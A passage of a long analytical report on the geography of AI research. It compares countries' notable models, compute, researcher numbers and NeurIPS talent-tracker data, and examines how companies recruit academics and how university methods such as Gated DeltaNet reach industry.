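| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | 5 | 1 |
| Australia | 14,540 | 53 | 14 | Not listed |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | 6 | Not listed |
| South Korea | 5,960 | About 12 | Not listed | 5 |

Europe had two notable models, one French and one British, so Germany and Switzerland had none. Stanford HAI's list of countries is selective, but it includes places with only one model, and neither Singapore nor Australia is on it.

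Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers for their size but have produced few or no notable models. This comparison may be unfair to small countries, because training a large model takes a certain number of people whatever the country's size. But the total number of researchers does not predict model output much better. Germany has eight times as many AI researchers as South Korea in these data, yet South Korea produced five notable models and Germany produced none.

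Zeki's count of AI researchers in South Korea is probably too low. It counts fewer in Japan than in Singapore, which is hard to believe and suggests that its methods miss many people in East Asia. Even so, South Korea has no obvious lead over Germany in academic AI, and it is not among the ten places that Stanford HAI lists for most-cited papers.

South Korea has large technology companies that chose to build models. LG's research laboratory had four notable models in 2025, so almost the whole Korean total could come from one firm. With numbers this small, a single company's decision can move a country several places up the table. South Korea also grants more AI patents per head than any other country, and its companies SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three leading makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Academic strength seems to help a country that also has companies like these,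 but it does not produce them by itself.

### Countries build on what they already study

Past research shapes future research. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) maps how AI topics relate and tests whether countries move mainly into topics close to their existing strengths.

They collected 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 and used a statistical model to sort the words in titles and abstracts into 150 topics. Two topics count as closely related if the same people tend to write about both, on the reasoning that a researcher who can do both carries skills from one to the other. A country specialises in a topic if this ratio is above 1:

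specialisation = (topic's share of the country's AI papers) ÷ (topic's share of the world's AI papers)

If robotics made up 6% of Japan's papers and 3% of the world's, for example, Japan's ratio would be 2. The ratio measures emphasis rather than quality or volume, so a small country can specialise in a topic while publishing few papers on it.

Zhou and colleagues compared the 1990s, the 2000s and 2010 to 2021. Countries were more likely to gain a new specialisation when they already specialised in related topics. The United States specialised in a broad mix of topics, including language and robotics, while China concentrated on computer vision and older statistical methods.

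For the second test, on citations, Zhou and colleagues scored each paper on how well its topics fitted the country's established strengths. Papers that scored about 0.6 were four times as likely to be among the most-cited 5% of their year as papers that scored about 0.1. The link remained after they allowed for the number of authors, the year, the field, and any foreign or company co-authors. A company co-author was associated with 34% higher odds of reaching the top 5%, and international collaboration with 24% higher odds.

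The result about citations is less certain than the one about topics. A country that specialises in many topics gets higher scores for nearly all its papers, and the analysis does not control for the country itself. Some of the effect could therefore come from American papers attracting more citations for other reasons, such as the fame of American universities. Adding the score also improved the model's fit only a little, so whether a paper is highly cited depends mostly on other factors.

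Zhou and colleagues measured papers and citations, and their data end the year before ChatGPT came out. Later events suggest that a country's research specialisms do not tightly limit what its companies can build. China's papers leaned towards image research, yet Alibaba and DeepSeek, both best known for language models, had 15 notable models between them in 2025.

### A paper needs four chips

Papers and models need very different resources, which is the simplest explanation for the gap between them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. Academics led 4,851 of the papers and company researchers led 1,425. The median paper used four GPUs. In a survey of authors, the median project had four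 contributors and took about four months.

A small team can do this because it seldom trains a large model from scratch. Only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. About half studied how finished models behave or run, and another 36% adapted them. Researchers most often used Llama models, which Meta built and released with open weights. Much academic work on foundation models therefore starts with a model that a company has already trained.

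The figure of four GPUs may be somewhat low. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and where Hao and colleagues could check, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out. Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations, but those institutions also have famous staff and good connections. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws that conclusion from papers on language processing. A researcher can write an influential paper with very little hardware, so papers are a poor sign of who can train a frontier model.

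Companies use far more computing power than universities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
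| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The University of Texas at Austin said in 2025 that it had more AI computing power than any other university, with over 5,000 GPUs, most of them in a new supercomputer called Horizon (UT Austin, 2025). *Opening The Future of Science* (TACC, 2026), from the university's computing centre, reports that Horizon's 4,000 GPUs are now running. These GPUs are newer and faster than the H100, but even if each one matched three H100s, Horizon would have less than 1% of OpenAI's capacity.

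OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers rather than develop models. But Horizon won't be used only to develop models either, since scientists will also use it to simulate galaxies, earthquakes and viruses.

The gap is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November 2026 the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

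### Money, data and engineers

Capital explains most of the difference in hardware. BCG puts the public commitment behind Horizon at $457 million over ten years and calls it the largest in the history of American academic computing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. By BCG's figures, these companies each spend $457 million in less than two days on average, though BCG says it happens "in a matter of weeks".

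The evidence is against BCG's estimate that about ten universities, which it does not name, have the technical depth, capital and scale to compete with leading companies in building frontier models. The best-equipped university in the United States has a tiny fraction of the chips that one company has, and universities working alone produced one notable model in two years.

Data are a smaller obstacle, though companies have an advantage there too. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers increasingly pay for text that is not freely available. In May 2025, Amazon agreed to license material from the *New York Times*. Careful selection can make up for some of the difference. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, removed duplicates and low-quality text from its training data and built Olmo 3, a model with nearly 90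 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls the two comparable on several benchmarks. That overstates Olmo 3's performance on at least one of them, a hard school mathematics test on which it scored 78% and four company models scored above 90%.

Engineering skill is harder to count. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examined how scientists use AI models and found that teams with industry co-authors were more likely to extend a model as well as use it, even after accounting for funding and computing power. Company researchers may bring know-how that university teams lack, or they may prefer such projects. If know-how is part of the reason, giving universities more chips would close only part of the gap.

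### What public computing schemes provide

The main American attempt to help is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers and teachers with computing time, datasets, models, software and training that government agencies, universities and companies contribute. The US National Science Foundation, which leads the scheme, says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private partners.

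In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. Its tasks include running a single national portal, supporting users and coordinating the organisations that supply the computers (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money does not pay for chips, because the award excludes research and the purchase of infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

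An older programme, ACCESS, allocates time on national research computers. It quickly approves small allocations for first projects and awards large ones by competition. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, and its current funding ends in 2027. Some states have their own schemes, such as New York's Empire AI.

These programmes can greatly help a researcher who has four GPUs, but they spread computing time over hundreds of projects, whereas training a frontier model requires an enormous amount of it in one place for months. NAIRR is better understood as support for research and training than as a public competitor to OpenAI. *Open Science, Closed Models* warns that when governments pay for scientists to use companies' models over the internet, more people can take part but they become more dependent on those companies. Open weights and regional computing centres reduce that dependence.

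### From a university paper to company models

Universities still invent methods that companies later use at large scale. One recent example concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. A standard model compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Processing a long book or a large program therefore takes a great deal of computation.

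In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and three colleagues, mostly at Swiss institutions, published linear attention, a version of attention that needs less computation. Their model keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each word, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the work. The drawback is that it adds new information without removing the old. If a text first gives a meeting time as three o'clock and then changes it to four, the memory holds a blend of the two.

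Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Lugano, proposed a remedy in 2021. Before storing something new, the model looks up what its memory already holds under the same heading and then stores only the correction. This is the delta rule, an old idea from neural network research. In a later form, which also lets old information fade, the update is:

new memory = αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ

W is the old memory, k is the heading (or "key") and v is the new information. The term αWk is what the faded memory returns for that key, so the bracket contains the error. β sets how much of the error to correct, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. When α is 1, this is the 2021 rule.

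The original method worked through a text one step at a time, which uses GPUs inefficiently. In 2024 a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a way to do many steps at once. The paper's first author, Songlin Yang, then worked with two Nvidia researchers on Gated DeltaNet, the version with fading, which they published in 2025. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) proposes a further refinement and cites this whole line of work.

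Companies adopted Gated DeltaNet within months. Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published a variant called Kimi Delta Attention the following month. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this variant replaces the single α with a separate value for each dimension of the key, so the model can forget some kinds of information quickly and keep others. *FlashQLA* (2026), a paper on running Gated DeltaNet efficiently across several chips, cites the technical report on Kimi K3, which Moonshot presents as a frontier model with open weights. K3 therefore probably uses a related method too.

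The early ideas came from Switzerland, which had no notable models in 2025. American researchers made the ideas practical, and two Chinese companies were then among the first to build them into large models. Because the papers were public, anyone could use the results, whichever country had paid for the research.

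## Where AI researchers train, move and settle

More researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now work in China than in the United States, which previously had the most. Almost all of those in China earned their first degrees there, while about two-thirds of those in the United States earned theirs abroad. Most researchers who settle in the United States stay, but the country seems to be gaining far fewer new ones than it did a few years ago.

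The evidence comes mainly from talent trackers, which are studies that look up researchers' education and employers and count them by country.

### How a talent tracker works

The best-known data series on where AI researchers train and work began in 2020 as the Global AI Talent Tracker, published by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions and focuses on neural networks.

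MacroPolo drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It recorded where each author earned a first degree and where they earned, or were still pursuing, their highest graduate degree. It also recorded where they currently worked and where their employer had its headquarters. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin. A country's retention rate is the share of authors with first degrees from that country who now work there.

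凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) recounts the career of Kaiming He, which shows how these rules apply to one person. Kaiming He took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Hong Kong. MacroPolo would code both as China, because it counts Hong Kong as part of China. Kaiming He then worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and co-wrote the most-cited research paper of this century there. During that job, the country of work was China but the headquarters country was the United States. Kaiming He is now a professor at MIT and has a post at Google DeepMind. When an author has two employers, MacroPolo uses the one in the email address on the paper.

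Trackers that infer a researcher's origin from their first degree can get it wrong. Fei-Fei Li, whose image collection was used to train AlexNet, grew up in Sichuan but took a first degree at Princeton, so such a tracker would count Li as American.

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). Their much larger sample covered 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to the conference and enter their own career histories. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that AI tools helped process the data and people checked the results.

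### More authors now work in China

The table combines figures from the published study with more exact ones from two news reports, The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

| Carnegie's figures | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors tracked | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 13% |
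| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| China's retention rate | 57% | 69% |
| US retention rate | About 90% | 89% |

The conference nearly tripled in size, so the number of US-based authors grew even though their share fell. If the shares in the table hold for all NeurIPS authors, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, and the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400.

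The share of authors working in China rose because more authors took first degrees there and more of those people stayed, and the two changes mattered about equally. In 2025, 41% of authors worked in China. The figure would have been about 33% if only the first change had happened and retention had stayed at 57%, and about 32% if only retention had changed.

The growth in Chinese-educated authors began well before these studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, people with Chinese first degrees made up 14% of NeurIPS authors in 2009 (only about 100 people) and a quarter in 2018.

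### China trains its own researchers and the United States imports them

The retention rates show that the two countries staff their research differently. Authors with Chinese first degrees were 57% of the sample, and 69% of them worked in China, so people who both trained and worked in China made up about 39% of all authors. Since about 41% of all authors worked in China, almost all of those working there had also trained there.

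In the sample, 13% of authors had American first degrees and 89% of those stayed in the United States, making up about 12% of all authors. Since 34% of all authors worked in the United States, only about a third of those working there were home-trained, and the other two-thirds had first degrees from abroad. Hindustan Times reports home-trained shares of 97% for China and 34% for the United States.

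China had roughly 4,170 authors in the sample, and only about 100 of them had foreign first degrees. The United States had about 3,510, of whom roughly 2,300 had foreign first degrees. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) notes that China has spent two years trying to recruit more researchers from abroad, with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants.

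Ma and Yang report that in 2025, 30 authors with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States for every one with an American first degree who worked in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but both ratios depend on a very small number of American-trained authors in China. About 1,830 Chinese-trained authors in the 2025 sample worked outside China, in all countries combined, so at most 61 American-trained authors could have worked in China. The same calculation gives at most 14 for 2022. A few dozen people could therefore explain the whole change in the ratio, and some of them may be Chinese nationals who went to college in America and then returned home.

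### Why the American "net gain" is not a yearly figure

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" while China had a net loss of 1,729. This sounds as if 2,145 more researchers moved to the United States than left it during the year. The figures turn out to be something else:

net gain = authors who work in the country − authors who took a first degree there

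For China, 40.6% of 10,280 is 4,174, and subtracting the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees gives the reported loss of 1,729. For the United States, 34.2% of 10,280 is about 3,516, and subtracting 1,369 gives 2,147, which differs from the reported figure by two because of rounding.

The net gain is therefore a stock (a count of people at one moment) rather than a flow (the number who move during a period, such as a year). Someone who graduated in Beijing in 1995 and moved to California two years later counts the same toward the American gain for 2025 as someone who arrived last month. The 30-to-1 ratio is also a stock, although Ma and Yang describe it as a balance of "talent flows".

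The size of the stock also depends on how many authors the study tracked. The formula gives an American gain of about 840 for 2022, so the gain seems to have more than doubled by 2025, although it fell as a share of the authors tracked.

| Workplace minus origin | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, authors | +840 | +2,145 |
| United States, share of sample | +27% | +21% |
| China, authors | −606 | −1,729 |
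| China, share of sample | −19% | −17% |

### Researchers already in America mostly stay

Finding out whether researchers are leaving requires following the same people over time, not just counting them at one date. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks people from MacroPolo's first sample, of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions at the time. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

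Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Those who went to China include five professors at leading universities, two senior figures at large technology companies and two founders, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. Losing ten people out of a hundred can matter a good deal if they are among the most influential.

Thirteen of the 100 people left in six years, a little over 2% a year. With a sample this small, the six-year loss for the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classify institutions by headquarters, so a person at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. KrASIA's statement that all 87 "were still in the US" is therefore slightly inaccurate.

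The result fits the longer record for doctoral graduates. The usual measure is the stay rate, the share of foreign students who remain in the country after their doctorates. Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-term rate at around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD. The 2022 edition of MacroPolo's tracker, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), likewise found that the vast majority of foreign AI researchers with American PhDs stayed. But long-term stay rates are slow to reveal a change because they only cover people who graduated years ago, most of whom chose America under earlier visa rules and when China had fewer good jobs in AI.

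Newer graduates may be behaving differently. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors who had taken graduate degrees abroad were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because they followed people who were already in America in 2019. The Economist's group includes people who graduated last year, in Britain or Singapore as well as in America, and went straight home.

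Part of the increase may also come from differences in who keeps publishing. A researcher who returns to a Chinese university will probably keep submitting papers to NeurIPS, while one who joins an American company's lab may stop and drop out of the data.

Reports of senior AI researchers leaving America for China are consistent with a small flow. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) cites recruitment firms that counted more than thirty high-level researchers making the move in twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before. Recruiters profit when the market looks busy, and their count is not a census. But even if it is right, thirty is small compared with the number of Chinese-trained authors at American institutions, which was probably well over a thousand in Carnegie's sample alone.

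The Business Times' *归国者* agrees that the number of returnees is still fairly small but adds that many hold important posts. It describes the offers a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore received from China before graduating. Large technology companies offered 2 to 3 million yuan a year for a technical management job, and universities offered an associate professorship with the right to build a research group. Others left for resources, including Zhu Song-Chun, who moved back in 2020 after 28 years in America to found a research institute in Beijing. He told a friend that China had provided resources unavailable in the United States.

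### Fewer people seem to be arriving

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. This number counts only people arriving, so it can fall even if nearly everyone already in the country stays.

The headline wording is probably not quite right, because Stanford HAI measures mobility by net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. A fall could therefore mean fewer arrivals, more departures or both. US net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025.

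Stanford HAI calls these numbers 12-month rolling averages, and they appear to be people per month. Each 2025 figure is a whole number divided by 12 (India's −16.92, for example, is −203 divided by 12), as a monthly average of a year's moves would be. If so, the United States gained about 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in the 12 months ending at the 2022 peak.

Both numbers are small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in the same data. The peak gain was under 2% of that total, and the 2025 gain was about 0.14%. If the flow fell to zero, the total would hardly change for several years. The United States can therefore attract new people at its lowest rate in over a decade and still have more AI researchers than any other country in these data.

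These data also come from Zeki and exclude China, so they are of little use for studying movement between China and the United States, which interests American policymakers most. Much of the decline may involve India. On Stanford HAI's charts, India's net losses and America's net gains both need a scale that reaches about 350 people a month, while 40 is enough for every other country. This suggests that many of the people America used to gain came from India.

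A smaller share of graduates seems to be leaving China. The Economist reports that about three-fifths of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees stayed in the country for graduate study. According to InfoCom, 20% of Tsinghua's engineers applied to American universities in 2026, down from 50% before 2020. Ma and Yang think China's booming job market and tighter American visa rules both contributed.

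America is probably missing a larger share of the next generation of Chinese researchers, as Sheehan and Zhuang worry, but that generation is much bigger. Among authors with Chinese first degrees, 43% worked outside China in 2022 and only 31% did in 2025. Scaled up to the whole conference, though, the number working outside China rose from about 1,900 to about 4,600. Among authors based in America, the share with Chinese first degrees also rose by four percentage points over the same period. America has therefore become more dependent on Chinese universities, even as their graduates have become less likely to leave.

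### A second count of the same conference

The Economist analysed NeurIPS 2025 separately, using MacroPolo's original method. It took a random sample of 600 papers and traced their authors, almost 4,000 people.

| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 10,280 | Almost 4,000 |
| How they entered the sample | Had a usable career history on OpenReview | Wrote one of 600 randomly chosen papers |
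| First degree in China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 13% | 12% |
| Working in China | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 34% | 32% |
| China's retention rate | 69% | 68% |

The two studies agree on the main points. They differ most on the share of authors with first degrees from Chinese universities, and that difference is probably too large to be due to chance. MacroPolo reported a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its 2022 sample of 186 papers, which matches the standard formula if each paper counts as one observation. The same formula gives about 4 points for 600 papers. The difference may arise because authors with Chinese degrees are more likely to fill in their OpenReview profiles.

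Carnegie's larger sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias, since the 60% of authors who are missing aren't missing at random. Hindustan Times adds that the sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang believe this affects the trend for Europe but not those for the United States and China.

China's lead in the sample is 660 people. To cancel it, the United States would need to lead by just over four percentage points among the 15,397 authors Carnegie did not track. That is possible, but The Economist still found China five points ahead in a sample that did not depend on OpenReview profiles.

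A count of lead authors is stronger evidence because it covers nearly the whole conference and so has almost no sampling error. The Economist found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had lead authors based in China than in the United States or Europe. Its figures appear to be 2,152 for China and 1,810 for the United States. The figures for all countries add up to about 5,760, close to the 5,823 papers the conference accepted.

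The starting point for the trend is less certain. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the original 2022 edition found that 42% of authors worked for American institutions and 28% for Chinese ones. Carnegie's figures for the same year are 46% and 27%, apparently from a larger set of authors than the 867 in MacroPolo's sample. Starting from 42%, the American share fell by 8 points instead of 12. China's rise is about the same either way.

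### Does a NeurIPS paper identify a top researcher?

Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of AI. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and four times as many in 2025, so its authors are now a less exclusive group. The tracker also counts every author equally, whether they had the main idea or ran a few experiments.

In 2022 MacroPolo also looked at a more selective group, 955 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, which it treats as roughly the top 2%. America's lead as a place to work was much larger in this group. A similar comparison for 2025 would better test whether China now leads at the very top.

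Incentives to publish also affect the count. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive company laboratories. Google was the top institution in the 2022 tracker and Peking University was top in 2025, a change that may partly reflect Google's researchers publishing less. A count of NeurIPS authors therefore probably understates how many leading researchers work in the United States, and the error is likely growing.

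Available lists of staff at American AI laboratories conflict on how many came from China or studied there. The Economist found that about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had Chinese first degrees, and the same share had American ones. Only 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese institution, although that list included marketing and design staff. Half the researchers on a leaked list from Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory came from China.

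Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend heavily on whom they count. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Zeki's American figure is nearly 16 times as high because it also includes people who produce datasets and models. Students make up 47% of the Chinese researchers in Digital Science's data, compared with about 30% in the West.

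Retention rates are also hard to interpret because Sheehan and Zhuang's workplace figures for 2019 include people who were still studying. A doctoral student in Beijing who plans to leave after graduating would count as retained, and a student in California who plans to go home would count as an American gain.

The Economist predicts that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. Extending the trend in Carnegie's shares linearly for another three years gives an even larger ratio. But linear projections are unreliable here because much of China's rise came from higher retention, which cannot exceed 100%. China's lead among published authors is well established, but it is unknown whether China also leads among the people who build frontier models, or by how much.

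### South Korea, Singapore, Europe and India

The table gives lead authors from The Economist, retention rates from Carnegie's data, and yearly net movement calculated from Stanford HAI's monthly averages.

| | Lead authors, NeurIPS 2025 | Retention rate | Net movement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,810 | 89% | +312 |
| South Korea | 244 | 77% | −21 |
| United Kingdom | 230 | Not given | +62 |
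| Germany | 210 | Not given (Europe 60%) | −29 |
| Singapore | 157 | Not given | −31 |
| Canada | 140 | Not given | −85 |
| India | 28 | 10% | −203 |

South Korea keeps a larger share of its researchers than any other country in Carnegie's study except the United States. KAIST, a science and technology university, rose twelve places to third among institutions. South Korea also had more lead authors at NeurIPS than Germany, which is further evidence that Zeki misses many Koreans. But Zeki's low count for Japan may be more accurate than it looks, because Japan had only 76 lead authors, about half as many as Singapore.

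Singapore, with about six million people, had about 26 lead authors per million inhabitants, compared with about five in the United States. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in Carnegie's table, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Zeki's data show Singapore losing slightly more people than it gained in 2025, but they exclude China, so they would miss anyone who moved to Singapore from a Chinese university.

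Europe's decline is less certain than Ma and Yang suggest in their summary. They conclude that Europe "has continued to falter", partly because ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the list of top institutions. But a university can drop out while its output is growing if others grow faster. Ma and Yang also found that Europe had become slightly more attractive as a place to work. Their sample is short of industry researchers, which affects the European trend. With Britain and Switzerland included, Europe had roughly 900 lead authors at NeurIPS, about half the American number. Its clearest weakness is that four in ten of its graduates work elsewhere.

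India has 50,460 AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, more than any country except the United States, but only 28 lead authors at NeurIPS. Its universities educate many more NeurIPS-level researchers than its employers keep. Of the 411 authors in Carnegie's sample with Indian first degrees, about 41 worked in India. The Indian share of all authors fell from 6.2% to 4% between 2022 and 2025, though the number of Indian authors probably rose because the conference grew so much.

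In 2023 MacroPolo thought India was getting better at keeping its researchers, because a fifth of them had stayed, compared with almost none in 2019. But its sample probably included only about 50 people with Indian first degrees, so a fifth was around ten people. Carnegie's lower figure of 10% is based on a group about eight times as large.

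## How company laboratories recruit from universities

Companies recruit AI researchers at every stage of a university career, from students on summer internships to famous professors. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers through American payroll records and found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Leading laboratories differ in where their people trained. More than half of the researchers named on the Chinese company DeepSeek's main papers seem to have studied and worked only in China, while the first 11 researchers Meta announced for its superintelligence laboratory had all immigrated to America.

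### From internships to whole laboratories

Recruitment often begins with an internship. A doctoral student spends a few months at a company laboratory, working with one of its researchers and using its computers and data. The company sees how the student works before it makes an offer, and the student learns to run experiments on a scale that few universities can afford. Akcigit and colleagues' earnings figures mostly leave out these internships, because they include only jobs held for three consecutive quarters.

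The most common route into industry is probably straight from a doctorate. In 2004 about a fifth of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to companies, and by 2020 almost 70% did. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) still relies on the 70% figure. That figure covers one year's graduates, whereas Akcigit and colleagues' 68% covers everyone working in the field, so the similarity is a coincidence.

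Openly published conference papers give companies a free way to identify researchers to hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found that AI conference papers predict a move to a top technology firm better than a move to a university post. To test whether the paper itself makes a difference, they compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Men were more likely than women to move to a top firm after a publication, while female students and postdoctoral researchers were more likely to get tenure-track jobs.

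Some professors divide their time between a university and a company. Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time work at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics began to earn a growing share of their income from second jobs around 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The true share is higher, because the American payroll records they used leave out most consulting fees.

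Companies hire new PhDs much more often than they hire professors away from universities entirely. In work that appears in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 professors at North American universities who accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, about 15 a year. They also linked these departures to fewer student start-ups.

A company that wants a whole group can buy a start-up the group has founded, as Google did with Hinton and two students, or make offers to an entire laboratory. According to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Uber "cleaned out" Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory in 2015. A group brings more than its members' individual skills, because people who have worked together already know who is good at what and which approaches have failed. More recently, companies have hired the leading staff of start-ups without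 buying the firms. Schneier, in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, says this has cost the hiring companies billions of dollars.

### Young researchers and large firms

Pay for the top AI researchers has changed greatly. Akcigit and colleagues report earnings for the top 1% in each sector, in 2015 dollars.

| Top 1% of AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
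| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | $1,548,000 |

The pay gap between industry and universities is smaller for ordinary researchers, but it has widened too. Men in industry typically earned about $120,000 a year in 2001–2010 and $158,000 in 2011–2021, while typical pay for men at universities fell from $99,000 to $93,000. Women earned less than men in both sectors, and the difference narrowed at universities but stayed about the same in industry.

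These figures predate the recent bidding for top researchers. Schneier mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more per year than 20 times the annual figure for industry's top 1% in 2021. The researcher had already co-founded a start-up, so Meta was not competing only with universities. Such an offer is also a poor guide to what a typical new PhD can expect to earn.

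Researchers who leave universities tend to be young. The median age of AI researchers fell from 39 to 37 in industry, while it stayed at 42 at universities. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the rise in departures to young researchers joining large established firms, which they define as at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google, founded in 1998, would have met this definition only near the end of the period, and Facebook, founded in 2004, would not have met it at all. The finding therefore applies to companies such as Microsoft and IBM at least as much as to the firms that dominate news reports.

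The study also uses "industry" loosely, to cover every employer outside higher education, including non-profit institutes and hospitals. An AI researcher is anyone who has published more papers in AI and neighbouring topics than in any other field, which can include an engineer who wrote one paper as a student. The shift toward companies is too large for these definitions to explain on their own, but the 68% does not measure the share of leading AI scientists who work at technology firms.

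In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki and colleagues found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, especially to big technology companies. Universities are therefore losing many of the people they would most like to promote.

### What happens to their research

Researchers publish much less after they leave universities for industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who moved permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all. Their earnings rose 63% more than those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also produced 530% more patents, but from a very low starting point. Their chance of patenting anything in a year rose by only six percentage points, so patents did not replace most of the lost papers.

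Industry's share of American AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, but its share of papers rose by only five, from 27% to 32%. These shares suggest that the average industry researcher published about 40% as much as the average academic in 2001 and about 22% as much in 2019.

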